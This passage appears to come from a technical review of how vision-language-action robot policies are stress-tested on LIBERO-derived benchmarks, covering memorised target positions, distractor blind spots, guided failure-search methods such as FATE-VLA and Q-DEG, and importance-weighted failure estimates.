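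The ten targets in LIBERO-Object start around two places on the table, 22.1 cm apart, with five tasks at each. A policy can memorise the target positions by learning only these two locations and which tasks go with each.

Allada and colleagues tried this shortcut with a hand-written controller that received the task number and no images. It aimed at the average saved positions of the soup can and the basket, and succeeded in 25 of 30 standard scenes. When they redrew only the can's position, from the full 5 × 5 cm region, it succeeded in 10 of 30. It succeeded in all 30 redrawn scenes when given the true positions, so the scenes were not too hard for it.

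In one task, the same controller's fixed movement succeeded in all ten attempts when aimed at the usual point, nine when Allada and colleagues shifted the aim by 1 cm, five at 2 cm and none at 4 cm. LIBERO-Long places targets at random within 5 × 5 cm squares, on average 1.9 cm from the centre, so a fixed grasp point would probably fail about half the time. π0.5 scores 92% on that suite, so it must be adjusting its aim to what it sees, at least over a few centimetres.

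The experiment with redrawn positions covers one task, and Allada and colleagues say they have not observed a trained policy using the shortcut. The only trained component they tested, a network that predicts where to aim, dropped from 19 to 13 successes out of 30, which could be chance. Showing that trained policies use the shortcut requires testing them with moved targets.

### Moving, replacing and removing the target

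For LIBERO-PRO, Zhou and colleagues defined new starting regions for every object the robot can move, keeping each arrangement physically possible and consistent with the task. They report displacements of 0.2 and 0.4 "units" but do not define the unit. If the unit is metres, as is usual in this simulator, the displacements are at least ten times the largest variation in LIBERO-Object's saved target positions.

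OpenVLA and π0, which average 97% and 96% on standard LIBERO, fell to about zero in all four suites. π0.5, which also averages 97%, fell to 38% in LIBERO-Goal and to between 8% and 20% in the other three. LIBERO-Plus reports only 76.5% for OpenVLA, and the 97% matches the score of the later OpenVLA-OFT, so the two studies may have tested different versions.

π0.5's 38% is an average over tasks that it almost always completed and tasks that it never did. With the objects moved, it put the bowl in the top drawer in 94% of episodes and the cream cheese in the bowl in 98%, but it never managed to put the bowl on the plate or on the stove. Each task has 50 episodes. If they all use the same new region, as this pattern suggests, the score for a suite depends on about ten new arrangements, and a different choice of regions could change it a great deal.

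Zhou and colleagues include UniVLA in a graph of success against displacement but give no score for it after the move. LIBERO-Plus gives one, as described below.

Zhou and colleagues also tested changes that should make a robot behave differently if it is looking for the target. They swapped the target for an unrelated object, removed it, or replaced the instruction with nonsense. The arm followed nearly the same path each time and reached for the usual place even when nothing was there.

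OpenVLA put the bowl on the stove in 94% of standard episodes, 100% of episodes in which the objects' appearance had changed, and none in which the objects had been moved. A policy that repeats one movement would produce these scores, but so would one that recognises a recoloured bowl and has never learned to reach the new place. The arm's reach for a missing object is stronger evidence of a stored movement than the low scores are, because only a stored movement readily explains it. However, the published paths come from a single task, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

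### Added distractors and displaced targets in LIBERO-Plus

Changing the layout did less damage in LIBERO-Plus than in LIBERO-PRO:

| Policy | Original scenes | Changed layout | Percentage points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 77.1% | 20.0 |
| π0 | 94.2% | 70.4% | 23.8 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1% | 39.4% | 39.7 |
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 31.6% | 44.9 |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 34.3% | 60.9 |

These scores come from Fei and colleagues' first analysis. Scores are slightly lower in the final benchmark, which leaves out the easiest scenes. Fei and colleagues tested ten policies, but not π0.5. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2026) lists π0.5 at 96.9% in original scenes and 86.0% with a changed layout, a figure taken from another study.

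Fei and colleagues tested the two kinds of layout change separately. Moving the target caused most of the drop in performance for π0, π0-FAST, UniVLA, WorldVLA and RIPT-VLA (a version of OpenVLA-OFT with additional reinforcement learning).

The overall scores give a rough idea of how large the difference was. If UniVLA succeeded in 90% of the scenes that only added distractors, those scenes made up at most 38% of the test, because 38% × 90% equals its overall score of 34%. At that share, UniVLA would have failed in every scene with a displaced target. If the share was 25%, it would have succeeded in about 16% of them. On the same assumptions, π0 would have succeeded in roughly 60% of the scenes with displaced targets, although it scored about zero in LIBERO-PRO. The size and direction of the displacement evidently matter a great deal, so a score for "moved targets" means little unless both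 are reported.

Fei and colleagues read the small effect of distractors as a sign that these policies had learned to focus on the target. They also conclude that the policies rely on remembered positions, which can also explain the small effect. A new object elsewhere on the table should not mislead a policy that reaches for a remembered position. Tolerance of distractors is therefore good news only if the policy can also find a target that has moved. The lack of a usual target position in VLATest may explain why distractors did so much more harm there.

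### Larger shifts and rearranged scenes

*LIBERO-X*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, has five test levels, each of which adds to the changes from the one before. Level 1 shifts objects slightly from their training positions. Level 2 shifts them further, depending on the free space around them. Level 3 rearranges the scene, for example by swapping the target with a distractor, and adds irrelevant objects. Levels 4 and 5 change the objects' appearance and the wording of the instruction.

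All five policies had trained on LIBERO-X's own demonstrations, which cover 600 tasks in 100 scenes:

| Policy | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 65.2% | 53.2% | 36.0% |
| GR00T-N1.5 | 43.3% | 32.9% | 18.7% |
| X-VLA | 30.1% | 22.6% | 10.3% |
| π0 | 29.4% | 21.9% | 11.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 29.0% | 17.6% | 8.8% |
| Average | 39.4% | 29.6% | 17.0% |

The low scores at Level 1 have causes other than displacement. The training set has about four demonstrations per task, compared with 50 in LIBERO, and the time limit is only 1.1 times the average human demonstrator's time. The change from one level to the next is therefore more informative. Larger shifts reduced the policies' successes by a quarter on average, and rearranging the scene eliminated 43% of those that remained.

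That is a steady decline, whereas the performance of OpenVLA and π0 collapsed in LIBERO-PRO. A policy with one stored movement per task would fail almost every time once the shift exceeded the gripper's tolerance. Policies trained on these more varied scenes seem to have learned something more flexible, although the two benchmarks may not shift objects by similar distances.

Level 3 combines two changes, so its 12.7-point drop can't be attributed to rearrangement alone. Swapping the target with a distractor is a particularly good test of memorised positions, because it puts the distractor where a robot relying on memory would reach for the target. Counting how often the robot picks up that distractor would tell us more about memorisation than the success rate does.

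LIBERO-Gen, the benchmark in *Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts*, groups its tests by how they relate to the training data. One level stays within the training distribution, another tests compositional generalisation (new combinations of familiar elements), and a third moves to new domains. Testing combinations separately is useful because a bowl can be in a familiar place but part of an unfamiliar arrangement. The best policy, π0.5, scored 64.0% on new spatial combinations and 21.2% on new task combinations.

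### Mapping failures by distractor position

A distractor's position can matter even when the target stays where it was in training. An, He and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Positional Blind Spots in Vision-Language-Action Models*, moved a single distractor around the table and kept everything else the same. They call an area a "positional blind spot" if placing the distractor there makes failure much more likely than placing it elsewhere.

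For a full map, they divide the table area into 14 × 14 squares, each about the size of the distractor, and run the policy with the distractor in every square. A cheaper search uses 7 × 7 squares and 20 episodes per square, or 980 episodes in total, about a tenth of what the full map needs. For each square, they calculate

LLR = log(L₁ / L₀),

where L₀ is the probability of the observed failures if the failure rate is the same everywhere, and L₁ is their probability if this square has its own, higher rate. If the square's failure rate is no higher than the rate elsewhere, they set the score to zero.

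For example, suppose 30% of the 960 episodes outside a square fail. If 15 of the 20 episodes inside it fail, the LLR (using natural logarithms) is 8.4, so the results are over 4,000 times as probable with separate failure rates inside and outside the square as with one shared rate. If 9 of the 20 fail, the LLR is only about 1.

If the true failure rate were 30% everywhere, we would expect five or six of the 49 squares to have at least 9 failures out of 20 by chance. The search always returns the seven highest-scoring squares, so it would report blind spots even for a policy that had none. An and colleagues checked the results against the full maps. On average, 64% of the area the search returned was in a real blind spot, and the search found 82% of the blind-spot area.

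The full maps are better evidence that blind spots exist, because high-scoring squares tend to be next to each other. An and colleagues measure this with Moran's I, which is near 0 when high values are scattered at random and approaches 1 when they are tightly clustered. On LIBERO, it ranged from 0.49 to 0.86 across the five policies.

With one distractor on the table, the policies failed in 15% to 36% of LIBERO episodes, averaged over all distractor positions. On a second benchmark, VLA-Arena, OpenVLA-OFT failed in 58% of episodes. The blind spots were in different places for different policies. They should have been in roughly the same place for every policy if the distractor were simply blocking the only way to the target.

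These results are evidence against the simplest version of memorisation. The target never moved, so a policy that ignored the rest of the scene would fail only when the distractor got in the arm's way. UniVLA came closest to this, with the lowest failure rate, yet it lost the most in LIBERO-Plus when the layout changed. Among the three policies in both studies, the order is exactly reversed:

| Policy | Failures with one distractor, target not moved | Points lost in LIBERO-Plus's layout test |
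|---|---|---|
| UniVLA | 15% | 60.9 |
| π0 | 27% | 23.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 33% | 20.0 |

Three policies are too few to establish a pattern, but one would expect this result if some policies attend mainly to positions and others more to what is in the scene.

### Memorised, or outside the training data

Zhou and colleagues conclude that high LIBERO scores largely reflect memorised movements. A milder explanation is that a policy may have learned to look for the target but have no experience of reaching to the new place, and neural networks often do badly on inputs far from their training data. Both explanations predict failure when the target moves, so a success rate of zero doesn't show which is correct. Several experiments provide better evidence.

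Ide and colleagues moved LIBERO-Object's targets by 4 to 12 cm, to positions outside both the saved scenes and the regions in the task files. They tried five new positions per task and kept the 27, out of 50, at which another VLA succeeded at least 75% of the time. The new positions are therefore within reach of at least one policy of the same general kind. They then tested five other policies, which executed either their default number of actions per camera image or ten:

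| Policy | Standard scenes, ten actions per image | Moved targets, ten actions per image | Moved targets, default setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 98.2% | 89.5% | 40.2% |
| SmolVLA-LP | 98.5% | 61.0% | 16.4% |
| SmolVLA | 94.3% | 36.9% | 13.3% |
| X-VLA | 97.8% | 22.1% | 22.3% |
| π0 | 87.3% | 12.9% | 8.6% |

X-VLA and π0.5 have nearly the same score in the standard scenes, but their scores differ by 67 percentage points when the targets are moved. In one task, X-VLA succeeded in every episode until the target was moved 8 cm, and then failed in every episode. A policy can therefore score high in the standard scenes whether it has learned to locate the target or has memorised its position.

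When π0.5 received a new image after every ten actions instead of its default 50, its success with moved targets more than doubled (last column), although the network and its training were the same. It could reach the new positions if it received images often enough to correct itself, so many of its failures at the default setting can't be due to missing training data or to a memorised path that it was unable to leave. X-VLA gained nothing from more frequent images, which fits a policy that keeps steering towards the old position.

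SmolVLA-LP is a version of SmolVLA, a smaller VLA, trained further on LIBERO-Plus data. Fei and colleagues' LIBERO-Plus training set adds distractors and varies the lighting and camera, but doesn't move the targets. If SmolVLA-LP was trained on that set, its training data didn't include the new positions, yet it succeeded 24 percentage points more often than SmolVLA. In that case, the absence of those positions from SmolVLA's training data can't alone explain its failures.

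Ide and colleagues also trained π0.5 further on demonstrations of three LIBERO-Object tasks, in which the target always started in its usual position. In one task, this training left success in the standard scenes at 100% but reduced success with moved targets from 93.3% to 34.7%. Success with moved targets fell in all 21 combinations of task and training method.

Part of that loss could come from the training procedure, which recalculates the scale on which the network reads and outputs movements. Changing the scale can reduce success by itself. Ide and colleagues repeated the experiment with the scale fixed, and success with moved targets still fell by 47 to 92 percentage points. When they used LIBERO's human demonstrations instead of scripted ones, the loss was much smaller, averaging 6.6 points over ten tasks. A script may repeat its movements more exactly than a person does, which would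 make them easier to memorise.

This experiment also shows that the two explanations overlap. The policy's recent training data was so narrow that it didn't cover the new positions and allowed the policy to succeed without locating the target. In LIBERO-X, where X-VLA was trained on 100 varied scenes, it lost only a quarter of its successes when the shifts grew larger, so its collapse in Ide and colleagues' test was probably due more to its training than to its design.

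Other evidence supports the milder explanation. Tsagkas and colleagues built a policy, w²VLA, that receives a map of where the target is in each image. For their LIBERO tests, they took this map from the simulator's data, so the policy did not have to find the target. Its success rate still fell from 88.6% to 67.3% in LIBERO-Plus's layout test. Added distractors may explain some of this drop, but it suggests that giving a policy the target's location isn't enough if its training rarely included the movement needed to reach it.

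Recording where the gripper goes is the most direct way to tell the explanations apart. Suppose the target moves 10 cm. If the gripper closes on the empty spot, the policy has repeated its old movement. If it reaches the target but fumbles the grasp, the policy has located the target but has had too little training at that position. If it stops halfway, the policy has adjusted, but not enough. Fei and colleagues saw the first kind of behaviour in a related test, in which they left the objects in place and changed the instruction from one item to another, such as from alphabet soup to tomato sauce. Success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to fetch the original item.

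## Searching for layouts that make a policy fail

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers chose all the test scenes in advance. That wastes episodes if the aim is to find failures. GR00T-N1.6, for example, picks up a single object in about 64% of random scenes, and the tester learns little from most of those successes. A guided search uses earlier results to choose the next scene. Two recent methods, FATE-VLA (June 2026) and Q-DEG (October 2026), apply this idea to robot policies.

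### Adaptive random testing

Kanwal and colleagues built FATE-VLA on adaptive random testing, a software-testing technique that dates from 2001. In *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2020) trace the technique to the observation that inputs that cause a program to fail tend to lie close together. If a program handles one input correctly, it will probably handle similar inputs correctly, so the next test input should be far from the earlier ones.

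The commonest version generates a set C of random candidates. For each candidate, it finds the distance to the nearest scene in S, the set of scenes already run. It then runs the candidate for which this distance is largest:

s* = arg max over c in C of (min over s in S of dist(c, s)).

Each scene in FATE-VLA contains one of seven objects, such as an apple, a spoon or a sponge, in a 45 × 40 cm work area. The search can vary the object, its position and its orientation. There are no distractors, so FATE-VLA searches for difficult targets and target positions rather than difficult clutter.

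The distance combines all three properties, so it depends on how the program turns them into numbers. Two positions in the work area are at most 0.6 m apart, so if the program numbered the objects 1 to 7 and measured positions in metres, changing the object would add more to the distance than any change of position could. Kanwal and colleagues do not describe the scaling.

### Adding a prediction of failure

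Once the results include at least one success and one failure, FATE-VLA trains a random forest to predict in which scenes the policy will fail. A random forest is a set of decision trees, each of which sorts scenes by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the object is in the left half of the work area. FATE-VLA uses 150 trees with up to 12 questions in a row and averages their predictions into a probability of failure. It retrains the forest after every scene.

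Kanwal and colleagues tried two ways of using the forest. The sorted version goes through the candidates from the most to the least distant and runs the first one that the forest expects to fail. If there is none, it runs the most distant candidate. The weighted version draws some of its candidates from near earlier failures and gives each one a score:

score = α·p + (1 − α)·(d − d_min)/(d_max − d_min).

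Here p is the predicted probability of failure, d is the distance to the nearest scene already run, and d_min and d_max are the smallest and largest such distances among the candidates. The weight α is i/N for the i-th of N scenes, capped at 0.85. In a search of 200 scenes, distance matters most at the start, and the forest's prediction gains weight until scene 170.

The following example uses invented distances and probabilities for three candidates:

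| Candidate | Distance d | Rescaled distance | Predicted failure p | Score at scene 20 (α = 0.1) | Score at scene 100 (α = 0.5) | Score at scene 180 (α = 0.85) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.81 |

At scene 100, B's score is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65, the highest of the three, so the program runs B. With the same candidates, it would have run A at scene 20 and C at scene 180. Adaptive random testing without the forest would always run A. The sorted version would skip A, where the forest predicts success, and run B.

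### What FATE-VLA found

Kanwal and colleagues tested four policies on picking up an object. Each search had a budget of 200 scenes, and they repeated it ten times. The table gives the median share of scenes in which the policy failed:

| Policy | Random scenes | Adaptive random testing alone | Sorted forest | Weighted forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6% | 36.5% | 65.3% | 62.8% |
| EO-1 | 36.7% | 38.0% | 60.0% | 59.6% |
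| π0 | 54.0% | 55.5% | 68.8% | 73.7% |
| OpenVLA | 95.3% | 95.7% | 97.0% | 97.5% |

For GR00T-N1.6, the sorted search found about 131 failures in 200 scenes, compared with 71 in random ones. OpenVLA failed in almost every scene, so a search could find few additional failures. For the other three policies, the guided searches had found more failures than random sampling within the first 50 scenes.

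Adaptive random testing without the forest raised the failure rate by at most 1.5 percentage points. A small gain is expected, because scenes spread evenly over the work area hit the difficult regions about as often as random scenes do. The technique is usually used to reach the first failure sooner, and 73% of the experimental studies in Huang and colleagues' survey measured it that way. But a policy that fails in 36% of random scenes already reaches its first failure after about three scenes, so the technique can't save many.

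In its original form, the technique also chooses new tests that are far only from tests the program passed. FATE-VLA's version chooses scenes that are far from all earlier ones, including failures, although another failure is most likely near a previous failure.

More failures do not necessarily mean more kinds of failure. Kanwal and colleagues therefore also measured the share of regions in which the policy failed at least once, and the share of the seven objects with at least one failure:

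| Policy | Regions with a failure: random | Sorted | Weighted | Objects with a failure: random | Sorted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.6 | 78.2% | 83.0% | 82.5% | 95.7% | 84.8% | 97.1% |
| EO-1 | 70.8% | 71.3% | 71.1% | 96.1% | 92.9% | 98.6% |
| π0 | 72.1% | 77.4% | 72.7% | 95.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| OpenVLA | 63.2% | 70.1% | 70.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.6% |

The sorted search found 84% more failures for GR00T-N1.6, but they covered only 6% more regions. Many of the extra failures were therefore probably in regions where random scenes had already revealed a problem, although coverage started at 78% and had limited room to rise.

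The regions are hard to interpret. Kanwal and colleagues separately measure coverage of target positions, which reached about 86% after 200 random scenes. This suggests a grid of roughly 100 regions. In such a grid, GR00T-N1.6's 71 random failures could cover at most 71%, but the reported figure is 78.2%. The failure measure must therefore use a different division, which they call "trajectory bins" but do not define. It is safer to use this measure only to compare search methods on the same policy.

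### How much of FATE-VLA's gain comes from layout

Kanwal and colleagues did not run a search with the object fixed, so their results do not separate the effect of position from that of object choice. Object choice could explain the entire gain. Suppose a policy fails 10% of the time with four of the objects and 70% of the time with the other three, regardless of position. It would fail in 36% of random scenes, about the same rate as GR00T-N1.6. A search that learned to pick only those three objects would reach 70% without learning anything about layout.

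Object coverage suggests that this happened to some extent. With GR00T-N1.6, the sorted search found nearly twice as many failures as random scenes did, but its failures covered an average of 5.9 of the seven objects, compared with 6.7 for random scenes. The weighted search kept finding failures across nearly all objects, so it is the better choice for a tester who wants to cover every object.

### Q-DEG's search and archive

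Q-DEG, by Zhao and colleagues, searches for scenes that are both difficult and different from one another. It changes 25 numbers in LIBERO-Spatial's pick-and-place tasks. Six set the camera's position and orientation, three set the light's position, and six set the colours of the background and of reflections. The other ten set the layout, with two coordinates for each of five objects.

The program starts with a bell-shaped probability distribution centred on the task's default scene. It draws eight scenes from this distribution, repairs any that contradict the instruction, and runs the policy four times in each. An optimiser called CMA-ES then shifts and reshapes the distribution so that the next eight scenes are more like the ones that scored well.

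The search accounts for feasibility through the failure rate, which it sets to 0 if all four episodes in a scene fail. The highest possible value is therefore 0.75, so the search gets the most credit for scenes in which the policy succeeds exactly once. Zhao and colleagues use the successful episodes as further training data, so a scene without any would be of no use to them.

"Different" refers to the policy's internal activity, not the arrangement of the objects. At the start of each episode, the program records the activity of the network's last hidden layer before the action output, which is 1,024 to 4,096 numbers depending on the policy. It averages each number over the four episodes, then uses principal component analysis to reduce them to two numbers, along the directions in which the activity varies most. These two numbers determine the scene's cell in the archive, a 100 × 100 grid.

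Two scenes with quite different layouts can therefore share a cell, and changing only the colour of the table may move a scene to a new one. The two numbers also preserve only about half of the variation in the activity, so the search cannot distinguish some scenes that affect the policy differently.

The search aims to maximise the sum, over all cells, of the highest failure rate found in each. Finding a second difficult scene in the same cell adds nothing to this sum unless it is more difficult than the first. With only four episodes per scene, ties are common and would give the optimiser little guidance. Each cell therefore has a threshold t, which starts at 0 and rises gradually. A new scene with failure rate f receives the score

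f − t − (size of any repair),

and the threshold then changes to

0.9t + 0.1 × max(f, t).

For example, suppose several scenes in the same cell each have a failure rate of 0.75 and need no repair. The first scores 0.75 and raises the threshold to 0.075. The second scores 0.675 and raises it to about 0.14. After ten such scenes the threshold is 0.49, so an eleventh would score only 0.26. A scene in an empty cell with a failure rate of 0.5 would score almost twice as much, so the search moves away from a difficulty it has already explored.

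If none of the eight new scenes has a positive score, the program picks an occupied cell at random and restarts the distribution around that cell's most difficult scene. The text requires the program to keep the most difficult scene available, but the printed pseudocode writes every new scene into its cell, so a literal reimplementation would let an easier scene replace a more difficult one.

### What Q-DEG found

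Zhao and colleagues tested π0-FAST, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 with a budget of 3,200 episodes per search, enough for 800 scenes. They compared Q-DEG with random scenes close to the default ones and with CMA-ES alone, which optimises for a high failure rate but not for variety. They counted scenes in which the policy both succeeded and failed at least once.

All three methods found hundreds of such scenes. Zhao and colleagues plot the counts without listing them, but report that Q-DEG and CMA-ES found about equally many for the first two policies and that Q-DEG found the most for π0.5. Random scenes near the default caused few failures in OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. Drawing scenes evenly from the whole permitted range also worked less well than searching, because most of those scenes were too hard. For OpenVLA-OFT, only 29 of the 800 produced both successes and failures.

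Q-DEG's scenes were the most diverse for all three policies. Diversity here means the average difference between the scenes' opening images, computed with DINOv2, an image-recognition network. Moving the camera or changing a colour also changes the image, so a high value does not necessarily mean the layouts were diverse.

The original policies' success rates in a held-out fifth of each method's scenes show how difficult they were:

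| Policy | Default scenes | Random search's scenes | CMA-ES's scenes | Q-DEG's scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 96.8% | 29.2% | 27.9% | 54.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.2% | 56.3% | 45.8% | 47.2% |
| π0.5 | 98.4% | 77.4% | 55.0% | 38.0% |

Q-DEG's scenes were much harder than the random ones for π0.5 but easier for π0-FAST, so the search did not always find more severe failures.

Four episodes are also too few to tell whether a scene is difficult. If a policy fails 10% of the time in a scene, there is a 34% chance that it will fail at least one of four episodes and the scene will count. This may explain why π0.5 succeeded in 77% of new episodes in the random scenes, even though each scene had caused at least one failure before.

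Zhao and colleagues did not test object positions separately from the other 15 numbers. Moving the camera could explain much of the effect, since that alone made π0 fail most of the time in LIBERO-Plus. Like FATE-VLA, Q-DEG is therefore evidence that guided search finds failures, but not that layout causes them.

### Searching over positions alone

An and colleagues' search for "positional blind spots" isolates the effect of layout because it changes only the position of one distractor. It is also the least adaptive of these methods, since every square of the table gets the same 20 episodes. An and colleagues compared it with an adaptive search that used the same total number of episodes. The adaptive search first ran five episodes per square, then divided the rest among the ten squares that looked worst.

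They used the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match, to measure how well each search recovered the blind spots in the full map. The even search averaged 0.678 and the adaptive one 0.500. An and colleagues suggest that the adaptive search relied too early on unreliable estimates. Suppose a policy fails 60% of the time in seven blind-spot squares and 30% of the time in the other 42. After five episodes in each square, about seven of the ordinary squares will have at least three failures, while each blind-spot square has a 32% chance of having two or fewer.

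Purely random positions scored 0.410, which is harder to explain. Random sampling would also put about 20 episodes in most squares, give or take four or five, so it should do almost as well as the even search.

*RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also moves a single added object, shifting it towards the gripper's path after each attempt. It aims to trigger unsafe behaviour such as collisions, rather than task failures, and did so in 95.5% of episodes with π0.5 within ten adjustments.

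### Correcting the failure rate for the search

Kanwal and colleagues describe GR00T-N1.6's success rate as dropping from 64.4% to 34.7%, but the policy was the same in both tests and only the selection of scenes changed. A search is designed to find failures, so the share of failures it finds depends on how well it works and how long it runs, and does not measure how often the policy would fail in use.

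Importance weighting can correct for this. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, use it to test robot policies on scenes that a learned model considers risky. For N scenes s₁ to s_N, the estimated failure rate is

(1/N) Σ [P(sᵢ)/q(sᵢ)] fᵢ,

where fᵢ is 1 if the policy fails in scene i and 0 otherwise, P(sᵢ) is the probability of that scene in use, and q(sᵢ) is the probability that the search would choose it. A failure in a scene that the search chose ten times too often counts for a tenth.

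Suppose 10% of the layouts in a kitchen are crowded and the rest are open, and a policy fails in 60% of the crowded ones and 10% of the open ones. Its failure rate in use is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 10% = 15%. A search that picks crowded layouts 80% of the time would, in 200 scenes, produce about 96 failures in 160 crowded layouts and 4 in 40 open ones, a failure rate of 50%. The weights are 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 for crowded layouts and 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 for open ones, so the corrected estimate is

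(96 × 0.125 + 4 × 4.5)/200 = 15%.

More than half of this estimate comes from the four failures in open layouts, so it is sensitive to chance. In this case, the search makes failures easier to find but estimates their frequency less precisely, with a standard error of 4.4 percentage points compared with 2.5 for 200 scenes drawn at random from the kitchen.

Weighting is more useful when failures are rare and their approximate location is known. He and colleagues tested a walking robot that failed about 3.6 times in 10,000 attempts. Ordinary random testing would need about 280,000 attempts to produce 100 failures. They also tested π0.5 on a real robot that had to put a banana on a plate. From 50 weighted trials, they estimated a failure rate of 11.2%, with a 95% interval of 6.2% to 16.7%. The weights were so uneven that the effective sample size was only 12.4.

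To apply the formula, a tester must know both P and q for every scene in the sample. The search may change q as it learns, as long as the tester records each scene's q at the time it was chosen. The search must also have some chance of choosing every scene that can occur in use, because weighting can't correct for a kind of failure that the search could never reach. He and colleagues ensure this by mixing some ordinary random draws from P into the search. If a fifth of the scenes come directly from P, no weight can exceed five.

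A tester who knows the probabilities only up to a constant factor can divide by the sum of the weights instead of N, which cancels the unknown factor. The resulting estimate is slightly biased in small samples because the sum of the weights also varies by chance, but the bias disappears as the sample grows.

Neither FATE-VLA nor Q-DEG reports the probabilities needed for the correction. In FATE-VLA, a candidate's chance of selection depends on the other candidates and on all earlier results, so a tester would have to estimate it at every step. In Q-DEG, the repair step can turn many different proposals into the same scene, which makes q even harder to estimate. If all four episodes in a scene failed, the tester would also have to count that scene as a failure again, rather than as 0.

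P is usually the harder one to obtain, because it requires a record of how often each kind of layout occurs where the robot will work. Without that record, a tester could use the scene generator's distribution as P, but the corrected result would then only estimate the failure rate that the tester could measure directly on random scenes. Kanwal and colleagues had already found that rate for GR00T-N1.6, 35.6%, without a search.

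## What the failure rates measure and why benchmarks disagree

Results from two benchmarks seem to conflict on how much distractors matter. In *RoboPRO*, clutter lowered success by 9 to 13 percentage points, while changes to the images, the instructions and the objects themselves lowered it by an average of only 2. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven policies with 22 perturbations. An added distractor was the mildest, with the policies keeping an average of 77.96% of their original success.

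In a third benchmark, *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 on 28 tasks, 16 for one robot arm and 12 for two. The 11 visual changes in their tests, which include distractors, lowered success by an average of 7.73% with one arm and 9.86% with two. Randomising the objects' starting poses lowered it by 12.9% and 51.4%, respectively.

### Similar losses, different rankings

RoboPRO reports how many percentage points a policy's success rate drops, while LIBERO-MOR reports the share of its success rate that it retains. By LIBERO-MOR's measure, π0.5 retained 87% of its success rate in RoboPRO's clutter, X-VLA 80% and π0 78%. Distractors therefore reduced success by roughly the same proportion in both benchmarks.

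The rankings differ largely because the benchmarks compare distractors with perturbations of different severity. The same distractor can rank as the worst problem when the other changes are mild and the smallest when they are severe. In LIBERO-MOR, Chen and colleagues cover up to 40% of the camera image, delay the robot's commands by up to five steps and add errors of several centimetres to the reported gripper position. RoboPRO's other perturbations are much milder. Both benchmarks blur the images, for example, but RoboPRO's only setting (σ = 0.5) matches the mildest of LIBERO-MOR's three. At LIBERO-MOR's strongest setting (σ = 4), π0.5 never succeeded.

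The two tests of distractors also differ from each other:

| Test | Distractors | Training included added clutter | Success without distractors | Points lost | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-MOR, average of 7 policies | 1 to 5, wherever they fit | No | 93% | 20 | 78% |
| RoboPRO, 3 policies, 80 tasks | 6 to 15, in the robot's path | Yes | 50–70% | 9–13 | 78–87% |
| RoboPRO, π0.5, 12 tasks | 6 to 15, in the robot's path | Yes | 79% | 27 | 65% |
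| RoboPRO, π0.5, 12 tasks | 6 to 15, in the robot's path | No | 71% | 47 | 33% |

RoboPRO's placement is harsher, but its policies were trained in cluttered scenes. When trained without clutter, π0.5 kept only a third of its success. Another version, trained on as much data as the clutter-free one but with half of it from cluttered scenes, did almost as well as the version trained on the full mixture, so the missing clutter explains the loss better than the smaller dataset does. The two benchmarks produce similar shares partly because RoboPRO's more relevant training offsets its harder scenes.

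The choice of tasks also matters. The same π0.5 lost 9 points over all 80 tasks but 27 over the 12 in the table, which RoboPRO's developers chose because their success rates were near the median. Tasks of middling difficulty tend to show larger drops, because a policy has little room to get worse at a task it almost never completes and may still complete a very easy one despite some clutter. The developers measured the other perturbations only on these 12 tasks, so the like-for-like comparison for π0.5 is 27 points against 2, which supports their conclusion more strongly than the headline figures do.

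### An unexplained loss in LIBERO-MOR

There is another reason to be cautious about the 77.96% figure. π0.5 succeeded in 97% of LIBERO-MOR's original episodes, 75.5% with one distractor, 82% with three and 93% with five. Each rate comes from 200 episodes, so chance can't explain the 17.5-point rise between one distractor and five. Song and colleagues found that some policies do better with a moderate number of distractors, but that would not explain why a single distractor lowered success so much.

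Success falls by a similar amount under changes that should hardly matter. Compressing the camera images to JPEG quality 90, which is barely visible, lowered π0.5's success rate to 74.5%. Chen and colleagues tested 66 combinations of perturbation and severity, and π0.5 scored above 76.5% in only two, those with three and five distractors.

The time limit is one possible cause. Chen and colleagues allow 220 steps for every task. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (Sawada and Kasahara, 2026) uses that limit only for LIBERO-Spatial and allows 520 steps for LIBERO-Long, which contains a quarter of the tasks. If the long tasks ran out of time in the perturbed episodes but not in the original ones, no policy could score above 75%, however harmless the perturbation. π0.5's highest scores under mild perturbations are almost exactly 75%.

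This explanation is a guess with two problems. Chen and colleagues describe the limit as the same for all episodes, and the results with three and five distractors exceed 75%. They suggest other reasons why success might rise with severity, including chance and differences between tasks. Whatever the cause, much of the apparent harm from one distractor may not come from the distractor itself. Rerunning the original scenes through the perturbation code with every change set to zero would show whether it does.

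### Leaving out the easy scenes

A benchmark's developers can also lower every score by removing easy scenes. Suppose a program generates 1,000 scenes, of which 400 are easy. Policies A and B both succeed in all the easy scenes, but A succeeds in 60% of the others and B in 40%. Their overall success rates are 76% and 64%. If the developers remove 300 easy scenes, the rates fall to 66% and 49%, and the gap between them grows from 12 to 17 points, even though neither policy has changed.

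Fei and colleagues made this kind of cut when they built LIBERO-Plus. They generated 500 candidates for each combination of four task suites and seven kinds of perturbation, or 14,000 in total, then used their baseline models' results to filter and balance the set, which left 10,030. Of the 2,000 candidates with a changed layout, 1,525 remained.

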